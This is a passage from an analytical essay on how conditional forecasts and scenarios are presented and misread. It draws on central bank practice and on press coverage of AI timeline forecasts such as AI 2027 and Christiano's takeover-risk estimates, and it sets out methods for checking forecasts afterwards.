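| Inflation, third quarter of 2029 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Staff proposed the central projection, and a majority of the committee agreed that it was a reasonable baseline. The nine members disagree about interest rates, and three of them voted in July to raise the rate. They can more easily accept the projection as a reasonable baseline than as the committee's forecast, which would be a stronger claim.

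A central projection gives the committee a reference point for describing the risks. According to the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026), the committee thought inflation was more likely to turn out above the central projection than below it. In April it had no central projection, so it could not describe the risks this way.

The scenarios also show how lopsided the risks are. Suppose the central case has a 50% chance and each of the others 25%. Expected inflation in the third quarter of 2027 is then

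0.25 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.25 × 4.1 ≈ 2.9%

which is 0.3 points above the central projection, although the two scenarios are equally likely. The adverse one is simply much further away. The weights are invented, since the Bank published none.

The Bank of England kept its fan charts despite Bernanke's advice to drop them. It bases their width on its forecast errors since 2004 and doesn't tilt them to reflect current risks, so the charts omit the upward skew that the committee describes in words. Staff have begun to check whether the scenarios together cover a reasonable part of the likely range.

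When a central projection is available, summaries tend to use it and drop the other scenarios. Scotiabank (2026) wrote that the Bank of England had returned to "a central scenario", with inflation at 3.2% at the end of 2026 and 2.1% a year later. By November, gas prices for the forecast period were about 65% higher than in July, slightly more than the adverse scenario had assumed. TNOnline's *BoE eleva projeções de inflação e crescimento do Reino Unido* (2026) reported that the Bank's new central projection put inflation at 4.0% at the end of 2027. This would have surprised readers who had kept only the July central figure, but the adverse scenario had already shown a path with inflation near 4%.

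The Bank of England also changed its scenarios in November. One of them, "weaker demand", keeps the central projection's energy prices but assumes that households and firms cut their spending, so second-round effects disappear. Comparing it with the central projection therefore shows the effect of weaker demand alone. The milder scenario in July could not be used this way because it also assumed lower energy prices.

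### The Riksbank and the European Central Bank

The Riksbank has at times published not only a forecast based on its own interest-rate path but also what would happen to inflation with a higher or lower path. This shows the effect of a different policy if everything else were the same, which the Bank of England leaves to simulations separate from its scenarios. Bernanke put this kind of comparison first in his list of uses.

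In May 2020, the Bank of England replaced its projection with a single pandemic scenario. A month later, the European Central Bank (ECB) published a baseline with a milder and a more severe scenario. The ECB also maintains a library of scenarios that it reviews continuously. Taylor recommends that the Bank keep such a library too, so that staff don't have to design scenarios from scratch during a crisis.

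### What an AI report can take from this

A report on AI timelines should have one scenario for each future that its readers would prepare for differently. If the main uncertainty is whether governments agree to a treaty, two scenarios may be enough, and a date halfway between theirs would describe neither. If there are three, the authors should say whether the middle one is their central forecast, because many readers will assume it is. Readers may still assume this about a scenario when the number is even. The IEA's Base Case, for example, is one of four scenarios but lies midway between the highest and the lowest.

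Whether to vary one assumption at a time depends on what the scenarios are for. Suppose a milestone needs 12 more doublings of effective compute. Training compute doubles either twice or once a year, and better algorithms add either one doubling a year or half of one. Dividing 12 by the total number of doublings a year gives the time to the milestone:

| | Compute doubles twice a year | Compute doubles once a year |
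|---|---|---|
| Algorithms add one doubling a year | 4 years | 6 years |
| Algorithms add half a doubling a year | 4.8 years | 8 years |

A report that gives only a "fast" scenario of 4 years and a "slow" one of 8 changes both assumptions at once, as the Bank did in April. Its readers can't tell that slower compute growth alone causes a delay of two years and slower algorithmic progress alone less than one. They can't work this out by splitting the four-year delay either, because the two changes together cause more delay than the sum of their separate effects. Someone who expects a chip shortage but no slowdown in research needs the 6-year scenario, which the report doesn't contain.

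But if algorithms improve mainly through experiments that need compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the 6 may not describe a possible future for long. A report can still include it, labelled as a calculation that shows how the model works, and reserve the word "scenario" for combinations its authors think could happen.

Authors who have a central forecast should publish it beside the scenarios, with a probability for each scenario if they can. Authors who disagree with one another can state how many of them accept the baseline as reasonable, as the Bank does, or give each person's date, as the AI Futures Project does. Authors who have only a reference case that nobody expects, such as progress without any new regulation, can still compare scenarios with it if they state that nobody expects it wherever its date appears.

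## How readers take conditional reports, and what presentation changes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems speed up AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by early 2028. In one of its two endings, the AI destroys humanity. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but their median estimates were later.

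Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one in five chance that events move at least that fast.

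However, his post first summarises the scenario in a paragraph that begins "we think" and describes the events of 2027 and 2028 without qualification. He asks only in the next paragraph whether the group really expects things to move so fast, and answers "Sort of no". Someone who quoted only the summary would, in good faith, have reported the scenario as the group's central prediction.

### The seven-year delay

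In January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner, which ran the Guardian's story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s rather than 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. Capacity Global described 2027 as the original report's "central estimate".

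The AI Futures Project responded by publishing its members' past median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. When a forecast gave only a year, it used the middle of that year.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
| The comparison in the press | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |

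The newspapers correctly reported that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but they made the change look almost three times as large as it was. The group found three mistakes in the coverage. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Several compared the year it had previously considered most likely with the new model's output or with Kokotajlo's new median. Several also mistook the default date on the group's website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's own forecast.

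The group accepted part of the blame for the second mistake, which it called "tricky" because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. The website had stated whose settings it used, but a reporter writing about Kokotajlo had little reason to check.

In October 2026, after the correction, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. Voss described the old most likely year as a median, and the news was out of date because Kokotajlo had since moved his forecasts to earlier dates, in April and again in August. Voss writes for a small website, so this example doesn't show how common the mistake was, but anyone who relied on the article would have thought the group was becoming less alarmed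 when it was becoming more alarmed.

### Did the authors invite the misreading?

*AI 2027* has a year in its title. In the foreword, the authors call the scenario their "best guess" and write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Critics also objected to how the story was presented. The group published it with five research supplements and the code for its simulations, which made it look like the output of a rigorous model. But the authors worked on the story and the supplements at the same time for months, and used the timelines model mostly to check that the story was plausible.

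The authors gave several warnings. The foreword describes the scenario as "one of many possible futures", and a footnote that was on the website from the start gave Kokotajlo's later median. He had also explained the difference between his most likely year and his median to a journalist. The group considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this would take a lot of time and change none of the implications. Kokotajlo later said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it.

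Scenario writers also have a good reason to tell a story about the most likely course of events. A scenario needs a date for every event, and separately chosen medians may not fit together. Aiming for accuracy is reasonable too, since concrete predictions let others check later who was right.

This defence explains why the story was set in 2027, but not why the later medians were in a footnote. In November 2025, seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". They could have included the same sentence in April. The difference between 2027 and 2028 hardly mattered at first to a government deciding whether to prepare. It mattered when the group published its next forecast, because to a reader who had taken 2027 for the median, the forecast then seemed to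 have moved several years later.

The group labelled its next scenario, AI 2040, a recommendation, and Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a proposal. The label may have contributed to that reading, but a treaty between governments is also easier to recognise as a proposal than a date is.

### Kokotajlo's warning in November 2026

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Kokotajlo left out that condition when he announced the forecast on X, in a post quoted by Zvi: "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all." Mother Jones accurately quoted the same sentence at the start of an article, so the condition was lost before any journalist was involved.

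Mother Jones added that such risks are not inevitable and gave sceptics' reasons for expecting the technology to progress more slowly. But it did not tell readers that the forecast assumed nobody would deliberately slow that progress.

The headline of *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that a superhuman AI researcher may come next year and gives no condition. But in the article, the sentence that reports the forecast begins with the condition that there is no significant deliberate slowdown in frontier AI research.

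Later summaries dropped the probability as well as the condition. On 27 November, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced a conversation with Kokotajlo by writing that he "of course, expects superintelligence next year". The group's published forecast was that, if nobody slowed AI down, there was a 35% to 65% chance it would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Kokotajlo may personally be near the top of that range, but Patel's wording omits the uncertainty.

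Some headlines avoid the problem through weak wording. According to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which would be true if they gave it a 5% chance. Zvi worried that people were making the opposite mistake and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario instead of a possibility.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

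Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto that month and then a podcast interview, speaking for himself each time. He mixed conditional and central forecasts but said which was which. The lectures appear in a post by Christiano and Wiblin, and the interview appears in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

| What Christiano forecast | Condition |
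|---|---|
| "Something like a coin flip" of an AI takeover | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| An "exceptionally high" risk of takeover, with an AI accident the most likely cause of death for most people in the room | None; he was allowing for realistic policy responses |
| "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of takeover within a year | None |
| Perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year | Developers do not slow down |

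He hoped the real risk of a takeover was much lower than 50%, because developers would not take the fastest possible course. He also stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion, not based on a model or a record of similar events.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, began by saying that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" for averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had given 50% as the risk on the most dangerous course, not as the best odds available, and had set no deadline. Wilkins quotes the condition two paragraphs later, so a careful reader could have corrected the opening, but someone who read only the first sentence would have come away with a risk five times the 10% that Christiano gave for the next year.

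Myle's *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings* keeps the condition in the same sentence as the coin-flip odds. It also adds a three-year deadline, which at least matches the period Christiano was discussing.

Even a sympathetic host can weaken or drop a forecast's condition. Rob Wiblin, introducing the lectures, put the risk at "perhaps as high as 50% if we don't take significant additional precautions". This condition is easier to meet than Christiano's, which is that AI is built in the fastest and easiest way. A company could add no precautions to its present ones and still not build AI that way. At the end of the same sentence, Wiblin spoke of driving the risk "down from 50%", with no condition. The written summary above his introduction states Christiano's coin-flip estimate correctly, though.

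So many people repeated the coin flip probably in part because Christiano gave no other number for the three-year risk. He described the risk he actually expects only as "exceptionally high", so anyone who wanted a figure had to use the conditional one. For the next year he did give a central figure, which needed no condition, and Constantin (2026) put it in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The headline is slightly more precise than Christiano was, because "more like 10% than 1%" could also describe a risk of 5%.

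Most mentions of the one in three chance of superintelligence include its condition, but headlines do not. Patel's summary adds "absent any slowing down" in brackets. Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* omits the condition from the headline and opening summary, then gives it in the article as "if the current pace of development continues". thezvi quotes the conditional forecasts at length and also keeps their conditions in the commentary.

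A headline can also mislead readers about a central forecast. Christiano's remark was about "most people in this room", but the headline of Gibbs's (2026) Newsweek article, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, changed these people to "you". Christiano knew roughly who was at his lecture, but not who would read the article. An 85-year-old reader is probably still more likely to die of heart disease, even if Christiano is right about AI.

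### A worst case that became business as usual

Conditional scenarios were taken as predictions earlier, in climate research. In the 2010s, climate modellers shared four standard pathways for greenhouse gases. The highest, RCP8.5, leads to nearly 5 degrees of warming by 2100. Many scientific papers described it as "business as usual", and newspapers then repeated the description.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in a 2020 *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. It would require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, while policies already in place pointed to warming of around 3 degrees. They feared that treating the worst case as the likely one would make cutting emissions look harder than it is.

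"Business as usual" can mean a condition, that governments adopt no climate policies, or a prediction, that things will go on as they have been. RCP8.5 assumed no climate policies, so the name seemed to fit, but its emissions were near the top of the range even among scenarios without such policies. Readers had mistaken an extreme case for the central one. Goodhart warned about a different mistake, which involved the middle of three scenarios.

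Later in 2020, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues disputed that RCP8.5 was a poor guide, pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within about 1%. That is a good argument for using it over the next few decades, but weaker evidence about 2100, because the pathways had not yet moved far apart.

The phrase "on current trends" in a compute forecast is similarly ambiguous, because readers can take it as either an assumption or a prediction about how fast compute will grow. "If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year" is longer, but it is clearly an assumption.

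### Citrini's scenario and the stock market

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment is above 10%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak. The introduction describes the piece as "a scenario, not a prediction".

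On Monday the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. Companies the memo had named as victims, such as American Express and the delivery firm DoorDash, fell several times as much. Many reports blamed Citrini, and some commentators treated the drop as proof that investors had ignored the disclaimer.

Investors had other reasons to sell that day. President Trump had announced new tariffs over the weekend, after the Supreme Court struck down earlier ones. IBM fell 13% after Anthropic announced that its AI could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language used on many IBM mainframes. Neither event explains well why a delivery company fell so sharply, so the memo probably had some effect on the firms it named.

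But investors could have understood the disclaimer and still sold. Suppose that the scenario would cut share prices by 38%, and that reading about it makes investors raise its probability by 2.6 percentage points. The expected loss is then 0.026 × 38% ≈ 1%, enough to account for all of Monday's fall. Some investors may have sold because they expected others to panic. The same fall could also have come from investors who took the memo for a forecast. To find out how readers took it, somebody would have to ask them what probability they thought Citrini gave its scenario.

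### What experiments have found

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how detail affects forecasts in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference to estimate the probability of an event in the following year. One group was given a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other was given a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break.

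An invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break, since every future with both includes a break. Yet adding the invasion as a cause more than tripled the average estimate (a geometric mean), from 0.14% to 0.47%.

A scenario like *AI 2027* contains dozens of such causes. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance given those before it, the whole story has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). Given Tversky and Kahneman's result, readers may still find the story more convincing with each added step. Alexander hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", and a detailed story is a good way to do that whether or not the timeline is right.

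Each forecaster saw only one version, though, so the results can't show which group was closer to the truth. The first group may have given too low an estimate because they hadn't thought of Poland. In that case, the added detail helped the second group notice a path they would otherwise have overlooked, as scenario writers hope it will.

Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. They asked respondents what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question instead asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. A forecaster could similarly write "in 20 of 100 futures, AI develops at least this fast".

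Ryan Rholes and Luba Petersen studied how people use a central bank's forecasts in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (2021). Participants in a laboratory repeatedly predicted inflation in a simulated economy, where their predictions helped determine inflation itself. Some saw the central bank's forecast as a single line, and others saw the line with a band around it, much like a fan chart.

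Participants disagreed less and made smaller errors with the single line than with the band. With the band, they were also less certain of their own predictions and trusted the bank's forecast less. The single line worked partly because participants could use it to coordinate. If everyone expects 2% inflation, inflation tends towards 2%. When the researchers removed this feedback, participants trusted the forecasts less. Expecting an AI milestone in 2029 doesn't make it arrive then, at least not in the same direct way, so the experiment is a weaker argument against showing uncertainty in AI forecasts. A reader who becomes less certain after seeing a wide range of dates has also understood the forecast correctly.

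Outside the laboratory, showing a range seems to do little harm to trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed, barely reduced trust in the figure or its source. Vague words about uncertainty reduced it somewhat more. These figures described the present, and people may react differently to ranges for the future.

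None of these experiments used a report on AI, so they don't show how many readers notice "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" in brackets, or how many take the year in a scenario's title as its authors' median forecast. They also don't show whether moving the condition to the title, or putting a central forecast beside it, would change what readers believe.

Researchers could easily run such a test. They could give half of a group of volunteers the November update with its published title, and the other half the same text with the condition in the title. They could then ask both groups what chance the authors give of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and what would void the forecast. Asking again a week later would show whether people still remembered the condition.

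### Putting the condition where people will copy it

The closest evidence on headlines comes from health news. Rachel Adams and colleagues ran a trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). For some releases, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, and for others they suggested an explicit caveat, such as that a study couldn't prove cause and effect. They then examined more than 2,000 resulting news stories.

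Press officers didn't always accept the suggestions, so the difference between the groups as assigned was small: 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, against 52%. The difference was larger when comparing the releases that press offices actually published. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% of the time when it didn't. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because careful press officers may also attract careful journalists. When a release contained a caveat, only about 20% of the stories repeated it. Cautious releases received about as much coverage as the rest.

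If AI news works the same way, more readers will see a condition in the title than one in brackets further down. The November coverage of Kokotajlo and Christiano fits this, but it consists of only a handful of articles.

In an invented example, a research group gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do all of an AI researcher's work by the end of 2029 if governments don't limit compute, and a 20% chance if they do. The group thinks limits are 30% likely, so its central forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

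| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | AI will take over AI research by 2029 | Even odds of automated AI research by end of 2029, 60% without limits on compute |
| Chart caption | All-things-considered forecast of research automation | Chance that AI can do all of an AI researcher's work by the end of each year. Solid line: our central forecast, with a 30% chance of limits on compute. Dashed line: no limits |
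| Summary sentence | AI will probably be able to do all of an AI researcher's work by the end of 2029 (assuming no limits on compute) | We give a 48% chance that AI will be able to do all of an AI researcher's work by the end of 2029. If governments don't limit compute, the chance is 60% |

In the first version, someone short of space will cut the bracket, because it comes last and the sentence is grammatical without it. The remaining sentence is false as a central forecast, because the group puts the chance of reaching the milestone by that date slightly below half. In the second version, an editor who cuts the end of the headline or summary leaves the central forecast, which is true on its own. An editor who quotes only the last sentence has to include the condition, because it comes before the number.

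The caption should be part of the image so that the condition isn't lost when people copy the chart, as can happen with the AI Futures Project's August dates.

The second version also uses one statistic throughout, the chance by the end of 2029, without switching to a median or a most likely year. When the group updates its forecast, it should give the new chance by the end of 2029 next to the old 48%, even if it now prefers another measure. If it also publishes a median, it should call it a median every time and list its earlier medians, as the AI Futures Project did in its correction. With such a list, newspapers could have compared 2028 with December 2030 without searching for either.

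The health trial supports putting the condition in the headline, though mainly through the weaker of its two comparisons. Adding numbers to words such as "probably" has better support. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by David Budescu and colleagues, found that people in 24 countries read "very likely" and "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their readings closer to what the IPCC meant. Tversky and Kahneman's survey question gives some support for counting futures out of 100.

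None of these experiments tested a central forecast printed beside a conditional one. The argument for printing both is based on the arithmetic and on examples such as Christiano's, whose central figure for the next year was reported accurately in a headline while his conditional coin flip was not. The argument for naming a single statistic is based on the coverage of *AI 2027*. Both measures require only one extra number or a few words, so they are worth adopting before anyone has tested them. A publisher who hasn't estimated how likely the condition is can't print a central forecast, but can write "we have not estimated the chance of limits on compute" in the caption.

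## Checking a conditional forecast after the event

The driver from the first section forecast that she would arrive at 17:40 on a clear road and 18:20 in a jam. If the motorway jams and she arrives at 18:30, she is 50 minutes later than her clear-road forecast. The jam accounts for 40 of those minutes, and the other 10 are the error in her forecast for a jammed road.

Forecasters who used a model can check a conditional forecast by rerunning the model with the actual path in place of the assumed one. The gap between the published forecast and the rerun is the path error, which comes from assuming the wrong path. The gap between the rerun and the outcome is the model error, which would have remained even if the forecasters had known the path in advance.

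### Two errors that partly cancel

A forecast assumes that training compute will grow fourfold over two years and predicts that the time horizon will also grow fourfold, from 10 hours to 40. In fact compute only doubles, and the horizon reaches 30 hours. Rerunning the model with the actual compute gives a prediction of 20 hours.

| | Growth in compute | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
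| Published forecast | Fourfold | 40 hours |
| Model rerun on actual compute | Twofold | 20 hours |
| Outcome | Twofold | 30 hours |

Because horizons grow by multiplication, it makes sense to express the errors as ratios:

total error = 30/40 = 0.75

path error = 20/40 = 0.5

model error = 30/20 = 1.5

The total is the product of the other two: 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. For inflation, economists subtract instead of dividing, so the two errors add up to the total.

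The outcome was only a quarter below the forecast because two errors partly offset each other. The model implied that the shortfall in compute would halve the horizon, but the actual horizon was 50% longer than the rerun predicted. Forecasters who looked only at the total error might make their model more pessimistic, when it was already too pessimistic. If compute then did grow fourfold over the next two years, the uncorrected model would predict 120 hours, but the outcome would be 180 hours if the model were wrong by the same proportion as before.

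The model error is whatever remains after accounting for the path, so it also includes luck, events nobody foresaw and mistakes in measuring the outcome. If the true horizon could be between 20 and 45 hours, the model error is between 1 and 2.25, and the model may have been right. The rerun tests the model only on the path that occurred. It can't show what fourfold growth in compute would have done, just as the driver's trip through the jam can't show whether the trip takes 40 minutes on a clear road.

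### The Bank of England's inflation forecast of August 2021

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4% late that year and then return gradually to 2%. In the last quarter of 2022 inflation was 10.8%, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. Bank staff broke down this error in the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

| Cause | Contribution to the miss | Kind of error |
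|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | About 4 points | Mostly path error: the assumed gas price for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% too low |
| Higher export prices abroad, with their usual effect on British inflation | Nearly 1 point | An error in the staff's own forecast of those prices |
| A larger and faster effect of those export prices than usual | About 2 points | Model error |
| Everything else, on balance | About 1 point | Mixed |

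The miss would have been larger if the Bank had kept to the interest rate path in its forecast. Investors expected a rise of 0.45 points, and the Bank eventually raised its rate by 5.15 points.

Taylor argues that the Bank would have predicted much of the inflation if it had known the energy prices and other global factors in advance and fed them into its forecast. That is true of about 5 of the 8.2 points. The forecast would still have missed the extra 2 points from export prices, because the standard models assumed that such prices affect British inflation slowly and incompletely. Staff estimated those 2 points afterwards by looking at which consumer prices had risen. "Global factors" fairly describes where the inflation came from, but it covers both path error and model error.

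The 4 points for energy may also contain some model error, because staff calculated them with a version of their main model that they had improved after the energy shock. If the 2021 version would have responded less to the same prices, the difference is a fault in the old model. In the compute example, if the forecasters reran an improved model and got 28 hours instead of 20, the path error would become 0.7 and the model error would almost disappear, even though the forecast they published would be no better.

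### Can a publisher blame every miss on its assumptions?

Taylor finds it strange to call a conditional forecast a failure when it missed because its assumptions did not hold, and compares this to marking this week's homework with last week's answer key. But reality always departs from the assumed path somewhere, so a publisher could use this defence after every miss, and each added assumption gives the publisher another possible excuse.

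The rerun limits this because it can also make a forecast look worse. Bank of England staff found that since August 2021, inflation had been on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than forecast two years earlier, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Errors in the assumed paths explained little of the gap. After the forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, energy prices fell further than the Bank had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. Inflation was higher instead, so correcting the energy path increases the unexplained error. Staff think second-round effects explain much of it, and that firms and workers may also have changed how they set prices and wages.

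A publisher is also responsible for choosing the path. In August 2022, with gas prices near their peak, the Bank's central forecast assumed that they would stay high. Futures markets implied a fall, which the Bank included only as an alternative scenario. It switched to the market path in November, and prices then fell even faster than that path implied. The long fall in GDP that the Bank forecast that autumn did not happen. A better path was available in August, so part of the path error was a mistake of judgement. Readers can score an assumed path like any other forecast, by comparing it with the alternatives available when it was chosen.

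Another safeguard is to compare forecasts that assume the same path, since a wrong path then affects all of them. Bank staff ran COMPASS, without human adjustments, on paths comparable to those behind the Bank's forecasts of 2015 to 2025. For inflation one year ahead, its typical error was about the same as the Bank's. Two and three years ahead, it was about 10% smaller, so the adjustments don't seem to have helped at those horizons. However, this comparison overstates COMPASS's accuracy because staff again used the version they had improved with hindsight.

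### Testing a record of forecasts without the model

Outsiders usually can't rerun a central bank's model. In *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, Faust and Wright (2006) devised tests that need only a record of past forecasts, the assumed interest rates and some economic data. The tests check whether a forecast was efficient, meaning that the forecaster made good use of the information available at the time.

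The usual test checks whether anything known when the forecast was made predicts its error. If a bank's inflation forecasts tend to be too low whenever the economy is growing fast, the bank has paid too little attention to growth. An assumed path can also make errors predictable, even when the bank has overlooked nothing. Suppose a bank assumes that its interest rate will stay at 4% when everybody, including the bank, expects 5%. Anyone could then predict that its inflation forecast will usually be too high.

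Faust and Wright therefore add the gap between the assumed rate and the expected one. In simplified form,

forecast error = γ · x + β · (assumed rate − expected rate) + surprise

Here x is information known on the day, and β measures how much the gap in interest rates changes the forecast. The full version has a separate gap for each quarter up to the date of the forecast. If the bank used its information well, γ is zero. The equation assumes that the effect of a gap is proportional to its size, which is reasonable only if the gap is small enough to be a modest intervention in Leeper and Zha's sense.

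The bank doesn't publish the rate it expects, so Faust and Wright tried two tests that don't need it. The first takes the expected rate from futures markets and assumes that the bank agrees with investors. The second uses the rate that the bank later set. Nobody knew that rate when the bank made its forecast, so the second test uses only the part of the gap that people could have predicted at the time.

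They applied both tests to 85 forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve, from 1988 to 1999, and 22 by the Bank of England, from 1998 to 2003. Using expected interest rates from futures markets, they found evidence of inefficiency in both banks' forecasts. Some of this evidence was stronger than when they ignored the assumed paths. Allowing for a forecast's condition can therefore strengthen the case against the forecast, because removing the errors that come from the assumed path can make other faults easier to see.

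The second test gave only weak evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were inefficient, and none that the Bank of England's were. Either the forecasts were inefficient and this test was too weak to show it, or the two banks expected different interest rates than investors did. In the 2008 version of the paper, Faust and Wright concluded that inefficiency may go unnoticed for longer when central banks publish conditional forecasts than when they publish unconditional ones.

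Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, still found little work on how to evaluate conditional forecasts. The tests would be hard to use on AI forecasts, since few groups have published even 22 comparable forecasts and no futures market shows how much compute people expect.

### Scoring the scenarios that came close

A publisher with several scenarios can check how long each one stayed close to events and score only its forecasts for that period. Howerton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*. From December 2020, the Hub asked several teams of modellers to project the epidemic months ahead under the same scenarios. A typical round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as how many people would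 accept a vaccine and how easily a new variant would spread. The teams produced nearly 1.8 million projections for the country and individual states.

The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until the arrival of a variant they didn't include. During those weeks, a combined forecast that averaged the teams' full probability distributions was consistently more reliable than any single model. Howerton and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of outcomes that fell within the forecast range, which should be about 95% for a 95% range. The combined forecast's coverage was close to its target while the scenarios stayed close to reality.

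An invented example shows why the two questions need separate answers. A forecast's 95% range contains 95% of outcomes in the first half of the period, but only 45% in the second half, after a new variant arrives. Overall coverage is 70%. Someone who saw only that figure would think the modellers had been overconfident about how epidemics spread, when their mistake was failing to foresee the variant. Managers who used the forecast to plan a hospital's winter staffing should still care about the 70%, because the misses harm the hospital whatever their cause.

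This method works only if evaluators can tell that a scenario has failed without looking at the forecast errors. For example, laboratories can detect a new variant from genetic samples, however accurate the projections are. If evaluators could declare a scenario over whenever its projections missed, coverage would always look good.

### Grading AI 2027 as a pace

The AI Futures Project checks its scenario AI 2027 by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 1 means that a quantity is changing as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 0.65.

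| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI solves 85% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |

The group converted the pace into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline. The scenario reaches superintelligence about 32 months after its publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take 49 months, until mid-2029, if the pace doesn't change. The group expected compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, so it moved the date to mid-2030.

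#### What the average mixes together

Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. A simple average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%. The group instead averages within each category first, which reduces the weight of compute. Its reason is that most of its uncertainty about timelines is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute. That is also a good reason to leave compute out of the average and report it separately, since the forecast is conditional on a compute path and the check should test the capability predicted from that path.

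Compute grew mostly on pace in 2025, while the SWE-bench score and the estimated speed-up of AI research fell behind. This suggests more model error than path error. The main reason for doubt is the group's best guess that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If so, the size of the largest training run, an important part of the path, also fell short. Rerunning the group's April 2025 model with the actual compute of 2025 would help separate the two kinds of error.

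#### A wrong starting point

The pace of the research speed-up is low partly because the AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. It had written AI 2027 before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was only about as high as its original estimate for early 2025.

Suppose a scenario starts from a speed-up of 1.3 and predicts 1.6 a year later. New evidence then shows that the true figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.3 at the end. Progress is zero when measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.3. When measured from the corrected starting point of 1.1, the speed-up rose by 0.2 instead of 0.3, which is 67% of the predicted pace. The first calculation measures how far reality is behind the scenario, while the second measures the rate of progress. A reply from the AI 2027 side on the blog Second Thoughts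 likewise attributes the low score mostly to a revised estimate of the level, not of the rate.

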